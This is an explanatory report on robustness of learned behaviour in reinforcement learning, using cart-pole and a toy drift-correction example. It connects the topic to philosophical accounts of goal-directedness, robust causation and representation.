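# Robustness of behaviour as invariance to environmental variation in reinforcement learning

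## Control tasks, policies and the conditions that can vary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. A learned behaviour is robust if it brings about the same outcome even when conditions in the environment change. Robustness therefore depends on whether a successful agent would still have succeeded had the environment been different, which one success cannot show. For example, an agent may balance a pole on a cart because its way of moving the cart suits poles in general, or because it happens to suit one pole of one weight on one track.

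Engineers face this question whenever they move a controller from a simulator to a machine. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller to swing a hanging pendulum upright by driving a cart back and forth. It worked in simulation, but on the laboratory rig it reversed the motor voltage so violently that the cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. Xu and Tran suspected signal noise, small errors in their model of the rig, and a training method that did not account for the motor's physical limits.

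### Cart-pole

The standard teaching example, cart-pole, closely resembles that rig. A pole stands on a cart, joined to it by a free hinge, and the agent pushes the cart left or right along a track to keep the pole from falling. The details below follow *Cart Pole*, the task's documentation page in Gymnasium, a widely used software library.

At each time step, the environment is in a state, here described by four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent observes these numbers and chooses an action, which is a push of fixed force to the left or right. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward of +1. This repeats until the episode ends, which happens when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. At the start of each episode, the program draws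 all four numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins nearly upright and still.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action based on what the agent has observed so far. One policy for balancing a pole is to push towards the side on which it leans. Another is to choose actions at random, as the agent does at the start of Gymnasium's introductory tutorial, *Basic Usage*, where it soon drops the pole. In current research the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numerical weights that determine which action it gives for each input.

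The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Researchers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return in cart-pole is the number of steps in the episode, at most 500. With γ = 0.99, a full 500-step episode has a return of about 99.3. The outcome is the result of interest in the environment, such as the pole staying up for all 500 steps, and it either happens or does not. A policy that drops the pole at step 490 gets nearly the highest possible return but does not achieve that outcome.

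### What can vary

The four numbers of the state change from step to step. Other facts usually stay fixed during an episode and determine what a push does. A short pole tips faster than a long one from the same angle, and the same push moves a heavy cart less than a light one. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, call such facts the context of a task. Their example is friction in a robot's joint, which hardly changes over a short run but rises as the joint wears. They describe a family of environments, one for each value of the context. These environments share the same states and actions but may differ in how one state leads to the next, in the reward, and in where episodes start.

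For cart-pole, *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) lists gravity, cart mass, pole length, pole mass and the force of a push as conditions that can vary. The list omits friction, which is absent from Gymnasium's track but present on a real one. Xu and Tran's model of their rig has thirteen physical parameters, including the damping at the hinge, the motor's electrical resistance and its torque constant, which helps determine how much force a given voltage produces. They also simulated noise in the measured state and in the motor command. The starting state can vary too, but unlike a change in gravity, which alters the physics at every angle, a new starting angle only changes where the pole begins.

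The difference can matter a good deal. Benjamins and colleagues trained a controller on a standard pendulum and then changed one feature at a time, from a tenth of its usual value to 2.2 times that value. Changes to the range of starting angles made little difference to performance. Changes to gravity or to the pendulum's length often ruined it. (Benchmarks of this kind return in the section on how robustness is tested in control tasks.)

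A policy's design conditions are those it was built or trained for. A claim of robustness also needs a test range, the set of conditions over which one asks whether the outcome still occurs. Agre and Horswill argue in *Lifeworld Analysis* that nobody can judge whether a pattern of behaviour is adaptive without knowing the agent's environment. Similarly, the claim that a cart-pole policy is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the test range.

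### Proximal and distal conditions

Psychologists faced a related problem when they tried to say what an animal is doing. In *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories* (1939), Fritz Heider classified theories by whether they describe behaviour in proximal or distal terms. Proximal terms refer to what happens close to the skin, such as stimuli, muscle contractions and limb movements. Distal terms refer to objects and results farther away, such as the food the animal reaches.

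In a control task, the proximal conditions are the agent's sensor readings and motor commands. The distal conditions are facts about the environment beyond its sensors and motors, such as wind, friction or the position of a target. Outcomes are normally distal too. In cart-pole, for example, the pole itself has to stay up, whatever the readings show. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues describe the difference as one of access in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, an introduction to a theory of judgment that grew partly out of Heider's work. A forecaster can observe today's temperature but must infer tomorrow's weather. Likewise, a cart-pole policy receives a reading of the pole's angle but can learn about friction only from how the cart moves. Sensor noise and motor strength are at the boundary between proximal and distal, since they determine how the world turns into readings and how commands turn into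 force. They count here among the conditions that can vary because the policy cannot set them.

Heider's best evidence for the distinction came from B. F. Skinner's theory, which was supposed to do without distal terms. Skinner had studied rats pressing a lever, and had conceded that the number of distinguishable acts that would move the lever was "indefinite and very large". All of these acts result in the lever going down. Heider pointed out that this is a distal description, and that Skinner found lawful regularities by describing the behaviour this way. Heider also quotes Egon Brunswik, who held that an organism may reach the same goal by very different movements, and L. T. Hobhouse, who imagined a philosopher from another planet watching a stone roll downhill and a man run for a train. An obstacle stops the stone, but the man goes round it.

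A result depends on both the movement and the conditions, so if the conditions change and the movement does not, the result generally changes too. Keeping the result the same usually requires a change in the movement that cancels the change in the conditions. Sometimes, though, the environment cancels the change. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom without a policy controlling it.

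The movement that produces a result matters as well as the result. Brunswik came close to saying that only the result matters, and Heider objected that a purely distal account would imply "action without muscle-contraction". Every distal result depends on some particular movement, so a fault at the proximal end, such as a jammed motor in cart-pole, can prevent it. It is also not always obvious which result a movement serves. Heider suggested displacing the moving thing and watching where it goes next. This test is relevant to the question of who chooses the outcome and the range of conditions.

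### Scripts, feedback, adaptation and retraining

Controllers differ in how far their actions can respond to conditions. At one extreme is the action script, a sequence of actions fixed in advance that ignores observations. Engineers call it open-loop control. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, developed methods for learning such scripts and used them to swing up a simulated pendulum. With no disturbances, the task needs no feedback at all. Keeping the pendulum upright is another matter. The upright position is unstable, so a small error grows, and a script contains nothing that responds to the error. (There is an exception, a trick known as vibrational control.)

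Scripts can still tolerate some variation. Eberhard and colleagues also trained them on two simulated walking machines whose starting state varied at random, over episodes of 100 steps. The scripts earned returns comparable to those of a standard learning method that uses feedback. Their explanation is that a controller does not need to react when disturbances are small and the system is stable and not chaotic. As with the marble in the bowl, the robustness comes from the body, which absorbs the variation, rather than from the script.

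A feedback policy is a fixed rule whose actions depend on the current observation. Besides the swing-up controller that broke the wheel, Xu and Tran trained a separate one for balancing, which transferred to the rig without trouble. This controller is a neural network that takes the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pendulum, and outputs a voltage. When the experimenters tapped the pendulum, the controller brought it back from tilts of up to about 14 degrees by varying the voltage from moment to moment, while the network's weights stayed fixed.

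An adaptive policy uses its recent experience to infer the conditions it is in, and changes its responses accordingly, without retraining. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of such policies, write it as

π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), with θ fixed at test time.

Here a_t is the action at step t, o_t is the current observation, C_t is the agent's stored record of past observations, actions and rewards, and θ is the parameters. Run and Ding call C_t the context, while Benjamins and colleagues use that word for a fact about the environment. Under Run and Ding's definition, extra input alone does not make a policy adaptive, because the record must contain evidence that can change later decisions in a way relevant to the task. How a network with frozen weights does this is still partly conjecture. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*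 (2025) reports the hypothesis that the network has come to implement some learning algorithm in its forward pass.

Retraining updates θ through further learning after conditions change. It is the usual remedy, but it is resource-intensive. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a changed task typically means repeating the whole training procedure to produce a new agent.

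The phrase "fixed policy" is ambiguous. It can mean that the actions are fixed, which is true only of a script, or that the parameters are fixed, which is true of scripts, feedback policies and adaptive policies until someone retrains them. The claim that a fixed policy cannot cope with a changing world is reasonable for fixed actions in an unstable task, but false for fixed parameters, as the tapped pendulum shows. From here on, we specify what is fixed whenever we use the word.

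### The running example

Cart-pole has no simple formula for where an episode ends, so comparisons between definitions of robustness are easier on something smaller. Take a single position x on a line, which changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + d.

The controller observes the position x(t) and issues the command u(t). The gain b is the distance that one unit of command moves the position, so it represents motor strength. The drift d is a constant push, like a steady wind, and the controller is not given its value beforehand. The position starts at 10, and the controller succeeds if the position is within 1 of zero after ten steps. The design conditions are b = 1 and d = 0.

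Adding up the ten steps gives

x(10) = 10 + [u(0) + u(1) + … + u(9)] + 10d.

The ten commands must therefore sum to −10 − 10d to finish exactly at zero. A different drift requires a different sum, so this is a simple example of how movements must vary to keep the result stable.

**Controller A** is an action script that always applies u = −1. Its commands therefore sum to −10 whatever the drift d, and x(10) = 10d.

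**Controller B** is a feedback policy that plays u = −0.5x. Substituting this into the rule gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d. At each step the position halves and the drift adds d. Subtracting 2d from both sides gives

x(t+1) − 2d = 0.5·[x(t) − 2d],

so the distance from the point 2d halves at every step. After ten halvings,

x(10) = 2d + (10 − 2d)/1024 ≈ 0.01 + 2d.

B settles towards 2d rather than zero because its command cancels the drift only at 2d, where the command is −0.5 × 2d = −d. More steps would not remove this offset.

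**Controller C** is an adaptive policy. Its first move is the same as B's, u(0) = −5, which takes the position to x(1) = 5 + d. Without drift the position would have been 5, so the difference between x(1) and 5 is d. From then on C plays u = −0.5x − d. The drift cancels, the rule becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), and nine halvings remain:

x(10) = (5 + d)/512.

| Controller | Kind | Command | Final position |
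|---|---|---|---|
| A | Action script | −1 at every step | 10d |
| B | Feedback policy | −0.5x | about 0.01 + 2d |
| C | Adaptive policy | −0.5x at first, then −0.5x − d | (5 + d)/512 |

A policy's actions can change while its parameters stay fixed. With no drift, the commands from both B and C begin −5, −2.5, −1.25. With a drift of 0.2, B begins −5, −2.6, −1.4 and C begins −5, −2.8, −1.5. A plays −1, −1, −1 in either case. B and C each follow the same rule in both runs, although C's stored estimate changes. Retraining, by contrast, can change the rule itself. After some practice in a drift of 0.2, a learning algorithm might replace B's rule with u = −0.5x − 0.2, and the new constant would stay in place until the next round of training.

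C assumes that the gain is 1 and that the drift stays constant. If the gain were really b, C would estimate the drift as d − 5(b − 1), so a weak motor would look like drift. C also measures the drift only once, so if the wind changed at step five, it would go on subtracting the old value. This is a small example of the stale evidence that Run and Ding treat as the central difficulty for policies that adapt from their own history.

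When the drift is zero, A ends at 0 and both B and C end at about 0.01. Someone who tested the three controllers only under their design conditions would find almost no difference between them.

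## Robustness as success in nearby conditions

The obvious way to tell controllers A, B and C apart is to vary the conditions slightly from those they were designed for and see whether the outcome still occurs. On this view, a behaviour is robust to the extent that it would also have succeeded in nearby conditions. Philosophers arrived at this idea while trying to distinguish agents that pursue goals from objects that merely move.

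### Fixed ends and variable paths

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo's movement towards Juliet with the movement of iron filings towards a magnet. If nothing is in the way, both go in a straight line, so an observer can't distinguish the two kinds of behaviour until something blocks the path. A card in front of the magnet stops the filings, which stay pressed against it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another route. James wrote that for the filings the path is fixed and reaching the end depends on accidents, whereas with the lover "it is the end which is fixed". *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (Usher, 2018) quotes the passage and builds a theory of responsibility on the contrast.

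Equifinality means reaching the same end from different starting points or by different paths. Its opposite is multifinality, where small changes at the start lead to different ends.

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goal-directedness in these terms, without mentioning intentions or purposes. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) reviews their work, including books by Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961). The philosophers differed over details, such as what sort of mechanism a goal-directed system must have, but shared two core ideas. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it compensates when something disturbs it, at least within a certain range. A falcon is both, since it heads for its prey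 from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves.

The two notions overlap, because a disturbance often puts the system in a new starting position. Suppose that in the running example, a gust at step five pushes the position 8 units off course. Controller B halves that deviation five more times, so it finishes 0.25 units from where it would have been, while Controller A finishes 8 units away.

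These theories had trouble with failed attempts. Braithwaite's version relied on observed successes, which left it unclear whether a cat that crouches at a mousehole all day and catches nothing is after a mouse. The usual fix is to add that the cat would have pursued a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of making this precise either admit counterexamples or become empty. One difficulty is that a failed attempt fits many possible goals, and the cat might have been waiting for a bird. Tests of a controller largely avoid that difficulty because the tester names the outcome beforehand, but the tester still considers what the controller would do in other conditions. If B misses the target in a drift of 0.8, that failure counts against it, but B may still have succeeded in most of the conditions that matter.

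### Two measures

The philosopher James Woodward made a similar distinction between causes in 2006. Every cause depends on background circumstances, but some depend on them more than others. A shot to the heart would kill in almost any circumstances, while a shot to the leg kills only if, for instance, no help is at hand. Woodward called the first kind of causal relation insensitive, or robust, and the second kind sensitive.

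Usher applies this to what agents do, and argues that the main source of robustness in an action's results is the agent's ability to correct course. His example, taken from the philosopher John Martin Fischer, is a driver who turns right at a junction in a car whose faulty steering would have blocked a left turn anyway. Fischer held that the driver is still in control, because the mechanism behind the decision would have responded to a good enough reason to do something else. Usher looks for control in the driver's ability to complete the same right turn if an obstacle appeared in the road, which he remarks is what a driving instructor wants to see.

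He proposes two ways to measure robustness. One is the fraction of possible situations near the actual one in which the effect occurs. The other is the distance to the nearest situation in which it does not. For a controller tested over a set of conditions, they are:

fraction = (total weight of the conditions in which the outcome occurs) / (total weight of the test range)

distance = how far conditions must move from the design conditions before the outcome first fails

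Usher's murder cases show how actions are meant to be ranked by robustness. Someone who shoots a victim in the heart causes the death robustly. Someone who lets the victim flee through a jungle with a 10% death rate does not, even if the victim dies there. Someone who keeps firing until sure the victim is dead causes the death even more robustly, because conditions would have to differ more for the victim to live.

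Usher says that the action stays the same while conditions vary, but for a controller this cannot mean the individual commands. B's commands in still air add up to about −9.99. Replaying them in a drift d would leave the position at about 0.01 + 10d, which is as sensitive to drift as A. B counts as robust only if its policy stays fixed and its commands can change.

Judging robustness also requires choosing where the causal chain starts. Usher starts with the intention, because a murderer who nearly decided otherwise is no less responsible for the death. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding starting point is the finished policy. The fact that another training run might have produced a worse policy is relevant to the robustness of the training method, not of this policy.

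### Scoring the running example

Let the drift d take any value between −1 and 1, all equally likely. As before, a run succeeds if the final position is within 1 of zero.

A ends at 10d, so it succeeds when d is between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range. B ends at about 0.01 + 2d and succeeds when d is between about −0.505 and 0.496, or half the range. C ends at (5 + d)/512, which is never more than 0.012 from zero in this range, so it always succeeds.

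If the drift varies only between −0.1 and 0.1, all three controllers succeed every time, so a tester who considered only light winds would have no reason to prefer the adaptive policy to the script.

The distance measure gives the same order here. A fails once the drift passes 0.1 in either direction, and B once it passes about 0.50. C would fail only beyond 507, an unrealistic figure that arises because the example doesn't limit the size of a command.

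The measures can also disagree. Suppose a programming error makes C stop issuing commands whenever its measured drift is between 0.02 and 0.04. The position then ends between 5.2 and 5.4, well outside the target, though C still works correctly at every other drift.

| Controller | Success, d from −1 to 1 | Success, d from −0.1 to 0.1 | Distance to nearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
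| B | about 50% | 100% | about 0.50 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 507 |
| C with the fault | 99% | 90% | 0.02 |

The faulty controller, C, is far better than A when judged by the fraction over the wide range, but five times worse when judged by distance. Both rankings are valid, because C is the better choice for someone who expects all sorts of winds and A for someone who expects almost still air. The ranking by fraction reverses when the range shrinks, so the fraction does carry some information about distance, but only for a reader who sees the scores at more than one width.

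Testers can estimate the fraction from random trials, which is a practical advantage. A hundred random drifts would usually put B's score within ten percentage points of the true value. But random trials are a poor way to find the nearest failure. A hundred drifts drawn from the wide range would all miss the faulty band about 37% of the time, and the tester would then report a perfect score.

### A formal neighbourhood

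*Life, uh, Finds a Way* (Baranski and Tani, 2024) defines the idea mathematically as part of a theory of how animals solve unfamiliar problems by searching through possible behaviours. The theory's basic object is a plan, a sequence of waypoints that a simple controller tries to reach in order. The plan succeeds if the controller reaches all of them.

Take a plan s = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) and a small positive radius εᵢ for each waypoint. The ε-tube around the plan, N_ε(s), contains every plan whose waypoints each lie within the corresponding radius of the original. The plan's reliability is

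r^ε(s) = (size of the successful part of N_ε(s)) / (size of N_ε(s)).

The tube contains infinitely many plans, so "size" has to mean something like volume. A plan is robust if r^ε(s) = 1 for some ε > 0. Baranski and Tani want this condition to exclude plans that need infinitely precise control, since these are useless with noisy sensors or motors.

The neighbours here are other plans, in an environment that behaves the same way every time. To get a definition for changing environments, replace the tube of plans with the set of conditions within ε of the design conditions. The definition then joins Usher's two measures. The fraction must be 1, and it must stay at 1 out to some positive distance. The largest ε for which this holds is the distance to the nearest failure, apart from isolated failures that take up no volume. (A controller that failed only at a drift of exactly 0.03 would still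 have a fraction of 1.)

This is a very lenient yes-or-no test. A passes with ε = 0.1, and even the faulty C passes with ε = 0.01. The test excludes only behaviour that fails under arbitrarily small changes in conditions, such as balancing a pole with an exactly timed script and no feedback. Comparing how large ε can get for each controller is more useful.

### Attractors

According to Usher, some behaviour succeeds across nearby conditions because the agent and its surroundings together form an attractor. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points, despite small disturbances on the way. At a bifurcation, where nearby paths spread apart, the smallest disturbance can change where the system ends up.

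To illustrate an attractor, Usher simulated a chase. The prey started at coordinates (500, 1000) and moved at constant speed, changing direction at random times. The predator started at (0, 0), moved faster, and headed for the prey's current position at each step. The prey took a different route in each of twenty runs, but the distance between them always shrank to zero. A predator of this kind gives up once something hides the prey. A person might work out where the prey was going and intercept it, which Usher treats as a more powerful version of the same loop between perceiving and acting.

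The difference between A and B fits this picture. If the starting position shifts by one unit, A's final position shifts by one unit and B's by 1/1024 of a unit. But an attractor does not guarantee success, since B's resting point, 2d, is outside the target for half of the drifts in the wide range. The attractor reduces the effect of changes in position, but changes in drift move the attractor itself. Usher's diagrams vary the starting state, which is the kind of variation that attractors handle best.

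A system can have an attractor without pursuing a goal, like the marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl. Usher's example is a tornado, which has robust effects for as long as it lasts. He therefore adds that control over the environment requires an agent that detects the state of its surroundings and makes corrections. The fraction and distance measures depend only on outcomes, so they cannot distinguish such an agent from a system that makes no corrections.

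### Robust outcomes and tasks

A definition that does look at the system's sensitivity comes from Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a book about how states inside a brain or machine come to represent things outside it. Shea calls an output a robust outcome function of a system if two conditions hold:

1. the system produces the output in response to a range of different inputs;
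2. it does so across a range of relevant external conditions.

His main example is reaching for a target. If an experimenter moves the target while the person's eyes are moving, the hand corrects its path and still reaches it, even though the person has not noticed the move.

The first condition excludes a ball that shakes itself all the time. Such a ball would reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but nothing it detects affects whether or how it shakes. The condition excludes Controller A for the same reason. In light winds, Controller A has a perfect score on the natural reading of "success" in both conditions, but it takes no input, so finishing near zero is not one of its robust outcome functions.

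For Shea, a system's behaviour can be robust even if it always uses the same method. A plant may scatter seeds in every direction so that some land in a patch of light, and its behaviour counts as robust if it also responds to several signs of the season in timing the release. Some philosophers also require the system to select from a repertoire of different means. Shea resists this requirement because natural selection often produces a single method that covers all cases.

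What Shea calls a task function requires both robustness and a reason for counting the outcome as success. He imagines an earthquake in an engineer's workshop that happens to assemble a small machine, which runs along a bench and always stops at a point T. Then an accident resets it, and from now on it always stops at T′. Robustness cannot settle whether the machine is now failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one, because its behaviour is equally robust either way. If there is a charger at T, and the machine has kept running because it recharged there, then stopping at T′ is a failure.

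Shea calls an outcome stabilised if past instances of it help to explain why the system still produces it. An outcome can be stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping an organism alive. A task function must be robust and either stabilised in one of these ways or intended by a designer. He includes design because someone could build a robot that reliably finds a power source and uses it to blow itself up. Blowing itself up would be the robot's task even though no feedback would reinforce it.

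The same issue arises in the running example. The policy u = −0.5(x − 3) drives the position towards 3 as dependably as B drives it towards zero. It fails only because we chose zero. A trained cart-pole policy has two sources for its task, since rewards during training reinforced whatever kept the pole up, and an engineer wanted that result. (This concerns how the policy came about. Whether it must go on learning is a separate dispute, to which the report returns.)

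In a reply to reviewers also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea argues that robustness and stabilisation tend to occur together because systems that produce useful outcomes robustly get the benefit more often, so selection and learning favour them. Learning can also directly extend the range of conditions in which a system succeeds. For example, people who put on goggles that shift their view 15 degrees to the left at first miss what they reach for, then improve over repeated attempts. Patients with damage to the cerebellum still correct a reach in progress but do not make this longer-term adjustment.

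The reply also discusses a frog that can still wipe an irritant off various parts of its body, using different limbs, after its brain has been destroyed. Shea accepts that this looks like a robust outcome function, and leaves open whether the frog represents anything. Robust behaviour is thus compatible with quite different inner workings, including a set of simple reflexes.

### Evidence from judgements of responsibility

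If robustness in this sense is part of how people ordinarily understand causes, it should affect how much credit they give. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado, Woodward, Usher and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments that tested this. They measured people's judgements of responsibility, not the performance of any controller.

In the first experiment, 102 people watched animations of a player throwing a dart. A throw near the centre earned three dice, a middling throw two and an outer throw one, and the player won if the dice added up to at least 6. The chance of winning was 1 in 6 with one die, 26 in 36 with two and 206 in 216 with three. About half of the participants rated how responsible the player was for the result, and the others rated how far the player had caused it. For wins, both ratings rose with the number of dice. Two rings earned each number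 of dice, and ratings did not differ significantly between the inner and outer ring, which suggests that participants were not simply rewarding a more accurate throw.

More dice also make a win more probable, so this result cannot separate robustness from a high chance of success. The second experiment was designed to separate them, using free kicks in football. Some players curled the ball around the wall of defenders. Others shot straight at the wall and scored only if the defenders happened to move. Each style had one player who scored about a third of the time and one who scored about two thirds. In a version where 22 participants watched sample kicks by each player, ratings of responsibility for a goal were clearly higher for the curled shots (p = 0.002). In a version where 20 participants read the success rates instead, the difference was not significant (p = 0.095). It was just significant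 in a repeat with 46 people (p = 0.045). A curled shot also looks more skilful, which could explain the difference without robustness.

The third experiment removed most of the difference in skill. Twenty students read about applicants preparing for an exam on one of two topics, picked at random. An applicant who split three days between the topics had a 50% chance of passing whichever came up. One who spent three days on a single topic had a 70% chance if it came up and 30% if it did not. With five days of study, splitting the time gave a 60% chance on either topic, while studying one topic gave a 90% chance if it came up and 30% if it did not. Among applicants who passed, those who had studied both topics received an average responsibility rating of 69.8 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for those who had studied only the topic that came up.

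This is the cleanest of the results, but it does not quite support the fraction measure. If the topics are equally likely, the two strategies have the same overall chance of success, 50% with three days and 60% with five. They differ in the number of topics on which the studying helps, and Grinfeld and colleagues define robustness by such a count of background circumstances. Similarly, a sailor who reaches port half the time in any wind has the same fraction of successes as one who always arrives in an east wind and never in a west wind, if the winds are equally common. The students' ratings were higher for the first kind of success, which also has the better worst case, the subject of the next section.

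The fourth experiment repeated the exam story with 60 students. Thirty rated responsibility, and again gave more credit for passing to applicants who had studied both topics. The other thirty rated how far the studying had caused the result, and gave higher ratings to applicants who had studied only the topic that came up (76.4) than to those who had studied both (63.6). The researchers argue that people judge responsibility from the applicant's point of view before the exam, when the topic was unknown, but judge causal strength in light of the topic that was actually set. Robustness concerns the first perspective. Once the actual conditions are known, a narrow preparation that happened to fit them was more effective.

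The participants also held applicants who had studied both topics less responsible for failing (46.9 against 67.2), even though these applicants' chance of failing was as steady across topics as their chance of passing. So people seem to care about steadiness in reaching the goal rather than steadiness as such.

Most of these samples were small, and Grinfeld and colleagues concede that some participants may still have inferred greater ability from the broader preparation. They also leave open how people would weigh the number of conditions in which an action works against its probability of success in each, for example when one action works 5% of the time in each of ten conditions and another works 90% of the time in a single condition. The experiments make it plausible that ordinary thinking about credit includes something like robustness, but they don't establish which measure an engineer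 should use.

### Two kinds of invariance

Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, object that such accounts fail to distinguish two kinds of invariance. A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. It is reliable if, with the background held fixed, it correctly predicts the effect for a wide range of values of the cause. Hooke's law, for example, gives a spring's force for many extensions, but fails once the spring is stretched too far.

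Reliability and stability can favour different causes of the same event. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because she could have chosen among many methods and days, each of which would predict the murder. The boss's decision is more stable, because a paid assassin will carry on through rain or a cold, and if she fails, the boss can hire another. An account that identifies the source of an event with its most invariant cause needs a way to weigh reliability against stability.

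This argument mainly targets a theory by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017), which uses both kinds. Usher avoids the conflict by relying on stability alone, but Tierney and Glick think this fails too. A distracted driver who hits a pothole is to blame for the crash, even if the pothole would have led to a crash under a wider range of conditions. The distracted driver is also to blame if the more stable cause is a careful truck driver who did nothing wrong. Usher could answer that his theory concerns effects that people bring about in pursuit of their aims, and neither driver was aiming at a crash. That answer limits the theory's reach, because people are often blamed for accidents.

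The objection matters less for robustness of behaviour, which doesn't depend on whether A or the wind is to blame. The distinction between reliability and stability is still useful, because A is a perfectly reliable cause in Tierney and Glick's sense. With the drift held at zero, the final position is 10 plus the sum of the commands, whatever the commands are. But A's particular commands no longer reach the target once the drift passes 0.1. Engineers who check only that a simulator predicts the effect of each command have tested reliability, not the stability a robust controller needs.

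These philosophers also disagree on a point that bears directly on the measures. In a thought experiment from the free will debate, a goddess arranges some atoms so that a man will steal a wallet thirty years later. Usher denies that she causes the theft robustly, because if it had rained that day, her arrangement might not have worked. Tierney and Glick reply that if it had been going to rain, she would have foreseen it and arranged the atoms differently.

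Whether a system counts as robust depends on what is held fixed when conditions change. Someone who knew the drift d in advance could write a script that applies u = −1 − d at every step and finishes exactly at zero every time. The scriptwriter is robust to drift, but each script works only for drifts close to the one it was written for. A score for "the system" can therefore look excellent because an engineer redesigned the controller for each condition. To test a policy, the policy has to be fixed before the conditions change.

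### What counts as a different input

In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez argues that Shea's definition lacks a criterion for which inputs count as different and which conditions count as relevant. Shea says that, for a mechanism tuned to 20°C, light counts as a different input but 19.5°C does not. Beyond this example, Shea advises looking at the facts of each case.

Sánchez finds two ways to read "robustness" in the absence of a criterion. On the weak reading, almost anything that natural selection has favoured is robust, so robustness adds nothing to stabilisation. The strong reading comes from a later example in Shea's book, in which a flower that closes at night has a robust outcome function if it responds to both temperature and light, but not if it responds to temperature alone. On this reading, robustness requires at least two channels of information about the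 same thing. Sánchez argues that the system's design is then enough to show that its behaviour calls for a representational explanation, which makes its history redundant.

Shea illustrates his theory with a toy machine that compares its position on a line with a target and moves until the difference is zero. He counts reaching the target as a robust outcome, if not a very impressive one. Yet the machine has a single channel, like the flower that fails the test. B in the running example also has a single channel and is almost identical to the machine. Perhaps a position reading of 10 differs from a reading of 5 in a way that 20°C does not differ from 19.5°C, since the two positions call for different movements. But Shea's definition does not include this distinction, and it cannot require different movements without excluding the plant that scatters its seeds.

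Shea told Sánchez in correspondence that robustness is a matter of degree, and that robustness and stabilisation are distinct but tend to occur together because of laws of nature. Sánchez replies that a theory meant to separate systems that represent from systems that do not needs a boundary, which a matter of degree will not supply. This seems right about representation, but it has little force against using nearby conditions to compare controllers, where a measure of degree is what one wants. *Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020) disputes a different part of Shea's theory, the claim that it fixes what an internal state represents without relying on the theorist's preferences. Egan accepts that systems produce robust outcomes by exploiting correlations with their surroundings, and her objection does not affect Shea's account of robustness.

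### Nearness needs a measure

The hardest problem for the view is defining "nearby". So far only the drift has varied, but the ranking changes if the drift stays at zero and the gain b varies instead.

With a gain of 0.8, C wrongly estimates a drift of 1 because the motor is weak, corrects for it for the rest of the run, and ends at about −1.92. A ends at 2, and B, which estimates nothing, ends at 0.06. If the gain is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, B always succeeds, while A and C each succeed about 20% of the time, even though C had a perfect score when only the drift varied.

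A single score can cover variation in both drift and gain, but someone must then decide whether a drift of 0.1 is nearer to the design conditions than a gain of 0.9. The physics doesn't determine how strong a push is equivalent to a given weakening of the motor. The distance measure makes this choice explicit because it needs a common unit, whereas the fraction leaves it implicit in the width of each range.

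Even with one quantity, the score depends on how the tester describes it. Suppose the gain b varies from ¼ to 4, and controller B succeeds when b is between about 0.41 and 3.59. If all gains are equally likely, B succeeds 85% of the time. The tester could also describe each motor by 1/b, the size of command needed to move one unit, which runs from ¼ to 4 as well. If all values of 1/b are equally likely, B succeeds 57% of the time.

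Counting conditions does not require knowing their probabilities, which Grinfeld and colleagues see as an advantage. Counting works for exam topics, which are already separate, but less well for wind, because a tester can treat all rough weather as one condition or divide it into ten.

One reply is to weight each condition by how often it occurs where the controller will operate, using wind records, for example. The fraction then becomes the probability of success there, and it no longer matters whether the tester describes motors by b or by 1/b. If the drift follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, for instance, A succeeds about 68% of the time and B almost always. However, people often worry about robustness because they do not know what conditions will arise, and in those cases they cannot supply the weights.

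Shea considers only relevant conditions, those that would affect whether the system achieves the outcome. This excludes the alignment of the planets but includes both drift and gain, and it does not determine how to weigh them.

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. When only drift varies, B succeeds at every value where A does, and between −1 and 1, C succeeds at every value where B does. So no weighting within that range could rank A above B, or B above C. When both drift and gain vary, B and C each succeed in some conditions where the other fails, so any overall ranking of the two depends on the weights. A tester can still report the scores separately, with the range and weighting for each. A later section discusses who should choose the range and weighting.

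## Robustness as guaranteed performance over a set of environments

A tester who has no weights for the conditions can instead judge a policy by its return in the worst one. This is the usual approach in robust reinforcement learning and in robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose exact physics is uncertain. A policy is robust in this sense if its return stays high in every environment of a specified set. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace the term "robust reinforcement learning" to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who wanted learning methods to allow for disturbed inputs and errors in the model.

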